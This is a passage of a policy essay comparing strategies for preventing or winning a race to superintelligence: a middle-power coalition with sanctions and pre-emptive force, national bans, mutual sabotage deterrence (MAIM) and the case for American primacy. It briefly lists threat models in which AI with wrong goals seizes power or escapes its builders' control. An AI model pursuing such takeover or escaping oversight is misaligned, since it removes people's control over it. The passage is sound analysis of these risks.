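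Most middle powers have few AI projects near these limits, so they would give up fairly little by making the promise. The trade rules would be a much greater burden. Members would impose comprehensive export controls on AI hardware and software going to non-members, and would restrict imports of AI services from them. Until a major power joined, a member would therefore be limiting its own citizens' and companies' use of the best American and Chinese AI. This would take revenue from the companies trying to build superintelligence, which is presumably one of the aims. Voters would notice, however, that it also put their country's firms at a disadvantage against competitors elsewhere.

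The group cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for restricting trade with outsiders. They are better precedents for the legal form of such restrictions than for their economic cost. Members of the chemical weapons treaty may not trade certain listed chemicals with non-members, but few businesses depended on those chemicals, while a great many might soon depend on AI.

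Other writers want middle powers to lead but don't ask this of them. NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, by Alex Capri, argues that the US and China have chosen rivalry over cooperation on safety, so building international safety frameworks falls to Europe, Australia, Canada and parts of Asia. But Capri wants them to work closely with Silicon Valley, while the group's plan would make Silicon Valley's products harder to buy.

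### Raising the pressure on states outside

The trade rules would apply to every non-member. A state that also pursued dangerous AI research outside the system of inspections would face penalties that grew with the danger:

1. Stronger export controls
2. Targeted sanctions
3. Broad embargoes
4. Complete economic isolation

The coalition would set its red lines in advance and attach a particular response to each, so that a government planning a forbidden project would know the penalty for crossing the next line. All members would respond together. If the Netherlands alone stopped selling chip-making machines to the United States, Washington could concentrate its retaliation on the Netherlands, but if thirty countries imposed the same penalty on the same day, Washington would have to spread its retaliation among them or accept the penalty.

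As a last resort, members would recognise the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. The UN Charter preserves each state's right of self-defence against an armed attack, so agreeing on this beforehand would give members a legal argument for using force before they were attacked. The target state, which would not have signed the agreement, would certainly reject that argument.

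Under the group's measures, weaker countries would threaten the two strongest, both of which have nuclear weapons, and it is far from certain that those two would yield. MIRI's plan also ultimately allows force, but mostly by the two strongest countries against weaker ones. The group concedes that its measures depart significantly from established custom. It argues that two sides able to destroy each other with nuclear weapons may settle into a stable balance, but that no such balance will form if one side in an AI race can pull permanently ahead, and states that wait for proof of the danger will have lost their chance to act. This defence depends on the same claim about ever-growing leads as the rest of the model, so a government that expects leads to be short-lived will find the case for pre-emptive force much weaker.

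### How the coalition would grow

The group recommends that the agreement take effect only when its signatories represent at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and at least 20 per cent of its population. Before then, a government could sign to show that it was willing without imposing penalties or provoking the major powers. This is a sensible answer to the temptation to let others go first, because no government takes on the full burdens of membership until enough others have promised to share them. Each signature also gives the remaining governments more reason to expect that they would not be acting alone.

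The population requirement is harder to meet than the output requirement. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea together produce more than a quarter of the world's output, which is more than enough, but they have only about 9 per cent of its people. Adding India, with nearly 18 per cent, would bring them well past the population threshold. If they instead added Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico, they would still fall just short, on 2025 population figures. India would therefore come close to deciding whether the agreement took effect. The requirement has the advantage of preventing the coalition from being a club of rich American allies, but it would also make the negotiations much longer.

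A coalition that barely met both thresholds would have a smaller economy than the United States, so it would rely on recruiting more members. Members would trade AI hardware freely with each other but restrict that trade with outsiders, so each new member would give other states more reason to join.

If most of Europe and Asia had joined, the United States and China could each badly damage the other by joining too, because the one left out would be cut off from the whole coalition, including its rival. The group thinks the competition might then reverse, with each government preferring to join rather than be the last holdout.

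That is an ingenious use of their rivalry, but it works only if being left out is worse than giving up superintelligence. A government that expects to have superintelligence in two years might accept isolation until then. The rivalry could also work against the coalition. If China joined first, many in Washington would see the agreement as a Chinese-led alliance against the United States, and joining would be harder to defend there.

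### When the group expects the plan to work

The group stresses timing more than any other condition. If middle powers unite early, diplomatic and economic pressure may be enough. Once AI has automated much of AI research, the major powers may become confident of reaching a decisive advantage, and even complete economic isolation may not stop a government that thinks total victory is close. The coalition's hold over the chip supply would also weaken over the same years as the major powers built factories at home. The plan therefore needs dozens of governments to negotiate and ratify a treaty unusually fast.

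A reader of the paper argued in an online comment that if American or Chinese leaders believed superintelligence was two to five years away, they would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at it. One author agreed that this was reasonable and said it was why the paper included the harsher measures. The author also expected the coalition to have to use at least some of its penalties, because governments were unlikely to organise quickly enough to avoid using them. In the worse scenarios, economic measures might still slow the major powers long enough for middle powers to "get more serious with their military deterrence".

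The same reader doubted that the coalition would hold together, since the United States can pressure members one at a time and make leaving attractive. The author admitted that the first version of the proposal did not address this and suggested very heavy penalties for defectors. Such penalties might keep members in but would also make governments more reluctant to sign, particularly those that depend on American protection.

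*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* relies more on conviction than on penalties to hold the coalition together. The United States could probably buy off a government that had joined for trading advantages, but this would be much harder if the country's leaders believed that even a successful superintelligence would put their state under permanent American rule, leaving it independent only in name. The coalition therefore needs leaders who are already deeply worried, and that worry has to last through elections and changes of government. The paper is largely an attempt to create it.

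### Weapons instead of a coalition

Another commenter drew a different conclusion from the same fear, arguing that middle powers will feel strong pressure to acquire weapons of mass destruction and commit themselves to using them. A country could probably develop such weapons, along with systems set to retaliate if an enemy disabled its government, for much less than the cost of building its own AI industry. It might also steal American or Chinese models. Deterrence would then let it stay relevant without coordinating with anyone.

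The commenter thought this most likely if governments did not expect AI to kill everyone and mainly feared losing their sovereignty. Joining a coalition, especially one with security commitments, also means giving up some sovereignty, so a proud or isolated government might prefer to spend the money at home and keep control of its own defence. Even some who favour bargaining with the United States see a use for nuclear weapons. Forethought advises middle powers that want access to American AI to keep the ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, because it would give them more leverage in later negotiations.

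The group's own reasoning partly answers this. If nuclear threats against an AI programme are vague and hard to believe when Britain or France makes them, they will hardly be more credible from a country that has just built its first bomb. A superintelligence might also find ways to neutralise the weapons, and they can't protect a country against a system that has escaped its builders' control. But a government worried mainly about foreign domination might accept all this and still feel safer with its own bomb than with a promise from thirty other governments.

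The coalition hopes to recruit both states that fear extinction and states that fear domination, and their different aims are a serious problem for it. A state that fears extinction has to stop the research everywhere, which it cannot do alone, while a state that fears domination might settle for a weapon, a favourable alliance or its own copy of a good model. The coalition's most committed members are likely to be governments that take loss of control seriously, and there may be fewer of these than governments that dislike depending on America or China.

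### Prohibition at home first

A government can ban superintelligence at home without waiting for the many others that an international agreement needs. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, September 2026) urges governments to prohibit superintelligence now rather than wait for "another warning shot". In June, Miotti had argued that the United States should first ban its development at home and adopt a policy of preventing it everywhere, then work with other countries on an international ban under the rule of "trust but verify". Members would prevent the development of superintelligence on their own soil and respond together if an outsider tried to build it.

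Miotti's list of responses is milder than the one in the paper he co-wrote. It includes export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence services, but not economic isolation or a right of pre-emptive self-defence. It also begins with the United States, while the middle-power plan is meant to work without it. The two proposals can be combined, since Miotti wants any willing government to act and the paper describes what the others could do if the United States refuses.

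Miotti's practical reason for acting soon is similar to MIRI's reason for restricting research. Better algorithms and more efficient hardware could, possibly within a few years, make the resources needed for superintelligence too small for anyone to monitor. Even a terrorist group might then be able to build one. He admits that Washington has little appetite for international cooperation, but replies that people said the same about nuclear nonproliferation, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because several countries acquired nuclear weapons during those years, and even one superintelligence might be too many.

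Miotti also expects support to spread across borders. He says that ControlAI began in Britain with no lawmakers behind it, but could later tell politicians in Canada, Germany and the United States that dozens of British lawmakers already recognised the threat. Each supporter made the next meeting slightly easier to get. Political ideas may well spread this way, but a legislator who signs a statement risks much less than a government that bans an industry.

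Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should prohibit superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition of states that will do the same. He thinks Britain is well placed to lead because it held the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and set up the first government institute for testing AI models. But the institute tests models only with the companies' consent, and Browne points out that it could not protect the country if someone built a superintelligence.

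A British ban would have some direct effect because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, but the company could move the forbidden work abroad. The ban would matter mainly as evidence of good faith, since a country that had already accepted the limits would be in a better position to ask others to accept them. Alfour doubts that any government will take this role. He thinks a single G20 country could once have made banning superintelligence its priority, but he now calls that combination of leadership and acting alone "quite unconceivable". He also warns that the political will may never return, because governments could become so captive that they lose any independent will to govern.

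Events in September 2026 partly bear him out. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that legislators in the United States and Britain had bills to ban superintelligence. More than 70 members of the British Parliament asked Andy Burnham's government to support MP Alex Sobel's bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

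The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI, create a federal Department of AI and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. A ban in the United States would stop many of the leading developers, which no British law could do. But the country would also lose its lead if Chinese companies carried on. Countries with fewer leading developers could ban superintelligence first with less to lose, though their bans would also have less effect.

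Any such law also has to define what it forbids. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits their bill would ban. A law that defines superintelligence by what it can do may cover ordinary products, or courts may spend years deciding what it covers. Banning the physical infrastructure would be simpler, but Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, reject a ban on new American data centres because it would leave companies free to build dangerous AI in other ways. MIRI's ceiling on computing power is easier to apply, but it would also cover new models similar to those already in use. The middle-power coalition would face the same choice when it drew its red lines, and all its members would have to agree on them before it could punish anyone for crossing them.

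## The case for mutual deterrence without a coalition

Both coalition plans need governments to agree on rules before anyone can enforce them. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) predicted that rivals would restrain one another without such an agreement, because none could safely let another finish building superintelligence. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

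A government that watches a rival automate its AI research doesn't need to work out whether the rival is more likely to lose control of the AI or use it to dominate other states, because sabotage protects against both. The rival knows this, so it must expect to lose its project before finishing it. If every capable state reasons the same way, none will try to build superintelligence and no sabotage will be needed.

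Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the center, replied to critics in AI Frontiers in September 2025. They argue that states already have the means to deter each other. Leading AI projects use billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money that it needs to compete.

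Mutual deterrence doesn't depend on trust. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Under MAIM, Russia wouldn't have to rely on that promise, but it would need spies to find out what the Americans were doing and some means of damaging their work. It could prepare both without anyone's consent, which is an advantage over a treaty that might take years to negotiate.

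Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks. Wildeford and Delaney, who both worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it is unclear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. A defender of the plan replied in a comment that it is both, because AI projects are currently easy to spy on and cripple, and states should try to keep them that way. The two claims need separate evidence. If China would not attack an American project, leaving that project exposed would not restrain anyone.

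### How deterrence fits with the rest of the plan

MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy. Threats of sabotage may restrain a government that could lose a large AI project, but they do little against a terrorist group with a stolen model. The second part, nonproliferation, targets such groups. The third, competitiveness, means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and securing a supply of chips that a war over Taiwan could not cut off.

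The three parts conflict in places. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a study of possible AI futures, notes that security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to stop non-state groups from stealing models, yet weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. That balance would be hard to achieve, because better security against criminals will usually hinder foreign spies too.

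The aim of staying competitive creates a similar problem. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by Hendrycks and colleagues, describes MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" as well as to prevent escalation. An American official could accept MAIM on those terms and expect to stay ahead, but a Chinese official might reasonably ask how to tell whether a rival is staying competitive or preparing to dominate.

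### From espionage to attack

Under the plan, states escalate from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that starts with the mildest measures gives its rival a chance to back down, and each further step shows the rival that the state is serious.

Hendrycks and colleagues would also have governments discuss which projects alarm them, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a bid for AI dominance. Over time, inspections would replace some of the spying. These measures are meant to make an existing danger more orderly, but a government would have to explain to its own public why it had built data centres with an attack in mind.

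For the threats to work, a state must be able to recognise a forbidden project in time, do it lasting damage, convince the other side that it would act, and offer some assurance that the other side will be safe if it holds back. Critics have found problems with each of these requirements.

### Recognising a forbidden project in time

Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. His example is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects the process to take months, which would give a rival time to notice and disrupt it.

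Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, thinks this line comes far too late. An AI system that can program well may already be able to do much of the research, so a developer could move from permitted to forbidden work very quickly. The developer could also cross the line gradually, with AI doing slightly more of the research each month and never enough at once to justify an attack. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside, and even the developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do. A model's abilities can also grow after training as people find better ways to use it.

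Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO member shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would.

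These examples show that ambiguity can deter, but in both cases the defender knows when something has happened, since a failure of the power grid, for instance, is obvious. With automated research, the state that made the threat may itself be unsure whether the conditions for carrying it out have been met.

Whether a rival would attack also depends on the speed of progress. Delaney notes that a very fast advance could catch the rival unawares, while a slow one might never give the leader a decisive advantage, in which case the rival would have no need to attack. Delaney thinks the advance will probably take months to years, which would leave China time to respond.

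In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that spies could track AI development well enough for deterrence to work. They can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms may matter as much. DeepSeek-R1 needed far less money and infrastructure than leading American models, and surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations. When Arnold wrote, at least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models, some at several sites.

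Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a bid for superintelligence and attack. Or it might miss a new model design until it was too late to respond. Even accurate spying could raise tensions, because information that shows how far a rival has come may also help the spying state catch up. And if each side believes the other is about to strike, each has a reason to strike first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes an earlier warning from him and two colleagues at RAND, the American research organisation, that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

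Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for talks and inspections would help. They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but governments that had prepared attacks and publicly promised to carry them out would find it easier to act on a false alarm.

They also want to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't see, and it needs inspections to see them. It could threaten something else its rival values, but that would be close to blackmail. Ordinary espionage partly solves the problem, because a state that knows roughly where its rival's largest data centres are could use that knowledge to press for a closer look. It would have much less to go on if the rival had hidden them.

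### Doing lasting damage

Sabotage that delays a project by three weeks will not protect anyone from domination. Abecassis notes that developers track a model's training closely and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and AI hardware is more varied and belongs to many operators. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing at a slower pace. He admits that the sample is limited. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could physically attack hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

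Delay still has some value. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state determined to go ahead would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. Dismissing requests for talks and inspections would also confirm its intentions. Delaney adds that a rival that had tampered with a model, or merely claimed to have, could make the model's owner afraid to rely on it for military work.

Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a harder problem. A state that gives up its programme loses about as much as a state whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose a project costs $500 billion and has a one in ten chance of surviving sabotage. On average, the attempt would still be worthwhile for a government that valued dominance at more than $5 trillion, about a sixth of America's annual output. Many governments would value it far more highly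 than that, and MIRI expects some actors to try whatever the threat.

Abecassis concludes that MAIM would have to rely on deterrence by punishment, which is more dangerous than deterrence by denial. Denial works by convincing a state that its attempt will fail, while punishment works by convincing it that the harm it would suffer outweighs the gains, even if it succeeds. Denial is usually more stable because the defender only has to spoil the attempt. If sabotage can only delay superintelligence, the threat has to include damage to other things the rival values, and possibly war.

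### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

The state that faces sabotage can make threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination later rather than nuclear war now.

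Public attitudes also favour the developer. Most people regard training an AI system as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage, and a government would have to reverse both attitudes before it could strike with much support. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that attitudes change with circumstances, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it. This makes covert sabotage quite believable, but it is much weaker evidence that a government would order an air strike.

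Delaney estimates about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as a forecast, taking the United States as the leader and China as the state that might attack. The figure is the product of three rough estimates: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then take action that delayed American development by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war.

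That sounds low, but an American president deciding whether to race would also consider the first two figures, which together imply a 42 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6) of Chinese attacks that set the programme back six months or more, with a real danger of escalation. That would be enough to deter some leaders. But all the figures are one analyst's guesses, and the American president and the Chinese leadership might each have very different ones.

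Delaney suggests that attacks on American soil would seem less far-fetched if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. That is hardly reassuring, because Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make such a war more likely.

How much China would risk depends on what it expects superintelligence to do. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes differing views on this. Fearon doubts that AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent. He points out that nobody could test a disarming strike under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or keep its command systems off any network. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state has less to fear from a rival's superintelligence and less reason to risk a war to stop it. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that a government that expects to be disarmed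 may attack even if its fear is mistaken.

### What a state gets for stopping

A threat against a state that goes ahead must also imply that a state that stops will be left alone. If China sabotaged American projects while it hurried to finish its own, the United States would have no reason to stop and good reason to retaliate. Delaney expects that a China frightened enough to attack would also accept limits on itself, and that Washington would accept a mutual slowdown much more easily than a surrender.

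The leader also has to reassure other states, which is harder. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that preventive war is especially likely if a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its adversaries. The paper favours cooperation over racing, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. But a state with superintelligence could break its earlier promises without much fear of punishment, and other states know this in advance.

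*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes promises that would be harder to break. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI systems, or use hardware that prevents those systems from acquiring certain capabilities. It could also change who in the government may use powerful AI and how the country decides to go to war. These steps would help only if foreign governments could verify them and believed that a later president would not undo them.

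Hendrycks and Khoja explain at length how to threaten a rival but say much less about why the rival would be safe after complying, which is the least developed part of MAIM. Their best answer is that both sides' projects would stay visible and vulnerable, so neither would have to rely on the other's goodwill. That works while the projects are roughly equal, but a trailing state would worry that the leader might find a way to protect its project first.

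### How it differs from the nuclear balance

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. The resemblance is weaker than the names suggest. Under MAD, a state can do nothing for decades while its enemy builds and keeps missiles. It has to act only if the enemy fires them, and by then there is little doubt about what has happened or who did it. Under MAIM, a state has to act before the feared capability exists, because afterwards it may be too late.

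Military writers usually distinguish preemption, striking an enemy who is about to attack, from prevention, striking earlier so that a rival never becomes strong enough to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM preemption, but most of what they describe is prevention, because the targeted project might be years from producing a usable weapon and its owner might have no plan to attack anyone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference in a formula. Suppose a nuclear power is thinking of striking first. With probability π it destroys the enemy's arsenal and wins a prize worth V. Otherwise it suffers retaliation that costs D. The attempt itself costs I. Striking breaks even when:

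V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

For example, if I = 1, D = 100, and the strike has a one in ten chance of success, the prize would have to be worth 910 to justify the strike. If retaliation were twice as destructive, the prize would have to be worth 1,810, so the reason to wait would be stronger.

In the paper's model of the AGI race, D disappears from the calculation. A state has no retaliation to fear, and waiting does not make a global catastrophe any less likely, because its rival may cause one anyway. The prospect of disaster therefore gives the state no extra reason to hold back, however terrible the disaster would be. Sabotage could change this, because a state that can stop its rival's project does reduce the danger by waiting, and a state that expects sabotage has something to lose by racing. Unless the sabotage led to war, however, that state would lose a research programme rather than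 its cities.

Mazarr goes further and says that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The nuclear balance held because each side could protect enough weapons to retaliate, so striking first was pointless. MAIM needs each side's projects to remain easy to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want AI projects to stay exposed, while Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its own. He also proposes a formal promise by both countries not to attack each other's AI development, better intelligence, continued investment and a broad effort to help society withstand AI-driven attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also argue for resilience, but their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it.

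Mazarr's advice depends on superintelligence arriving as he expects, gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country gains absolute power. If he is wrong, a promise not to attack might only help the leading country finish building it. Resilience also helps little if another country loses control of its AI. A well-protected project is harder for outsiders to stop if it starts to go wrong, and a society that can withstand a cyberattack may not be able to withstand a hostile superintelligence.

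Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. It doesn't depend on retaliation, so it doesn't need a protected arsenal or proof of who carried out an attack. It also has to last only for some years, until states can build something more stable. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China both have them, and there is no known case of one nuclear power repeatedly sabotaging another's most valued industry without a war.

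Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states know little about each other's abilities and intentions. If MAIM slowed development without making it more visible, it would lengthen that period.

### Where deterrence meets the coalition

Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect threats to be enough forever. They say minimal versions of MAIM need no new treaty, but more stable ones include verification and enforcement. They think fear of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse, and that these inspections would make a binding agreement possible. Hendrycks and colleagues foresee that states might eventually develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits.

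By that stage the plan looks much like a coalition. The remaining disagreement with MIRI is mostly about order. MIRI wants governments to agree on a halt and then enforce it, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect enforcement to come first and lead to agreement. They also disagree about where to draw the line. Abecassis's earlier line, at chip-making and large data centres, would make the threat clearer, but it would also restrict much AI development that Hendrycks and colleagues would allow.

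Deterrence would probably work better if states coordinated their threats, since, as with the middle powers' penalties, no single country would bear all the retaliation. If China sabotaged an American project while running a similar one itself, Washington would see the sabotage as an attempt to win the race. Washington would find a demand to stop harder to dismiss if Japan, Germany and India had joined in making it and China had already accepted the same limit. The states would still not need to trust one another much, but they would need to agree on the limit and on what to do when someone crossed it.

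Delaney thinks any such arrangement needs verification to survive, since a state that cannot check on its rivals will be tempted to break out before they do. The leading state may also refuse the arrangement. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could protect its AI projects, conceal their progress and threaten massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear lines, and it would keep an American victory possible.

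## The case for staying ahead or bargaining for access

A government can believe that superintelligence would be immensely powerful and still think a coalition against it is a mistake. Americans who take this view usually want their own country to build it first, while people with the same view in countries that have no chance of doing so want a share of whatever the winner builds.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, find four assumptions behind the case for it:

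1. AGI, or something similarly powerful, is possible soon.
2. Whoever controls it while competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other state is already racing, or probably will.

If all four hold, a country that stops only gives its place to someone else. Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Supporters of American primacy add that nobody could make China keep a promise to stop. They also say that a developer far ahead of its rivals can pause to fix a safety problem without losing first place.

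A Chinese official who accepted the same four assumptions would conclude that China had to race too, and American speeches about winning would help confirm the fourth. Supporters of primacy can answer that it matters who wins. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. That may be a good reason for Germans or Canadians to prefer an American victory, but it gives China no reason to accept one.

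### The Trump administration's version

During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China in AI, and that this lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

Trump himself went further in September. In an essay on the 12th, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Two days later, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He also called the existential threat a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist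 scheme'*.

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and said he was "not going to stifle growth". He compared people who warn of extinction with those who had warned about global warming (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). He also said the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

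Two days later, before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi, however, said publicly that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported.

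Trump has adopted the aim of the primacy argument but not its concern for safety. A lead gives time for safety work only if the leader intends to use the time that way, and a president who considers the danger a hoax has no reason to. His administration did start to set up a system for policing AI developers in October, so it may act more cautiously than his speeches suggest. But the Justice Department is an odd choice for this role, because punishing a company after it breaks the law does little to protect against a system that nobody can shut down.

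Bessent's remark is more plausible. A country that is behind has more reason to want limits, because they would stop its rival from pulling further ahead. But the same lead makes the country in front less willing to accept them. The protocol Bessent described in May was meant to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, which would not weaken the United States in its competition with China. His remark is some evidence that a lead makes a rival willing to negotiate, but not that the leader will then accept limits on itself.

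Each side also suspects that a slowdown would help the other. In *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, Hsiao (2026) reports that Chinese state media called the developers' proposal an American strategy of containment. Both suspicions can be reasonable because they fit different proposals. China would catch up if only American companies slowed down, while the United States would keep whatever lead it had if both countries stopped at the same time.

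### Whether a lead buys time for safety

An American lead would allow about six months of caution, based on MIRI's 2025 estimate of how quickly China would catch up. MIRI thinks the safety problem may take decades, so it would consider six months almost useless. Someone who expects AI to do the safety research would consider them much more useful. If AI sped research up tenfold, a leader that used the six months for safety could do as much research as would take five years at the present pace.

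Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing makes such restraint unlikely. They borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer stays safe as long as its systems are less capable than the most capable system it knows how to handle. Safety research raises that limit, and testing shows how close the developer is to it. But testing is useful only if the developer can stop when the results are bad, and a developer in a race has strong reasons to continue.

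They also object that racing leaves less time for safety work at every stage. If a race doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI systems, or use it for safety research, before a stronger one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need advanced systems to study, since results from weak ones may not carry over. That is true, and it is a reason to build stronger systems eventually, but it isn't a reason to build them twice as fast.

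A country can keep its lead without racing by slowing its rival down. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter export controls to keep America as far ahead as possible. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that he would also accept "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" in a safety agreement that restricted China's AI too. This is a stronger position than Trump's, because America could move more slowly and still be first. Its weakness is that China would have to accept limits on its AI from a government that was openly trying to hold it back.

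### What the winner would win

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even a country certain to win should not want this race. They count five separate ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- AI with the wrong goals takes power.
- A small group uses obedient AI to take power for itself.
- A rival goes to war to prevent a defeat.
- Rapid changes weaken one institution after another until society breaks down.
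- Competition leads people to hand over decisions to AI bit by bit, until they no longer have any real control.

A technical solution to alignment would remove only the first danger. Addressing the others requires laws, treaties and changes in how people live, which take time no matter how capable the AI is. A race also encourages secrecy, so the public would know less about what it had to adapt to.

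A supporter of primacy could reply that the winner would have plenty of time for all this afterwards. With no serious rival left, it could slow down, and people would face less competitive pressure to hand over their decisions. This is probably the most attractive part of the case for winning. But it doesn't address the risk of a war that starts before the race is over, and it assumes that the winner would be far enough ahead to slow down safely.

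The paper doubts that anyone would get so far ahead. Progress may be gradual, in which case a country whose AI had reached level 30 could dominate one still at level 15, but not one at level 29. People who expect a decisive advantage often imagine instead that AI at some particular level will defeat any AI below it. Theft would also keep the gap small. On a common five-level scale of computer security, only the top level is meant to withstand the best-equipped foreign spies, and most observers put the AI companies at two or three. Reaching four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. A government that stole the leading model would still need the skill to run and improve it, but it would have closed most of the gap.

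If leads are small, winning brings less, but so does losing. An American official who believed this could worry less about coming second.

### A rival who races regardless

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its opponent will race regardless, and they consider such certainty unrealistic. They estimate that each side does best to hold back if the other does too. Many supporters of primacy think China has clearly decided to race, so the disagreement is largely about China's intentions.

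In July 2025 the two philosophers did not think an AGI race was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and companies let anyone download many of the best models. They also cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no sign in China's public statements or known investments that it was racing to AGI.

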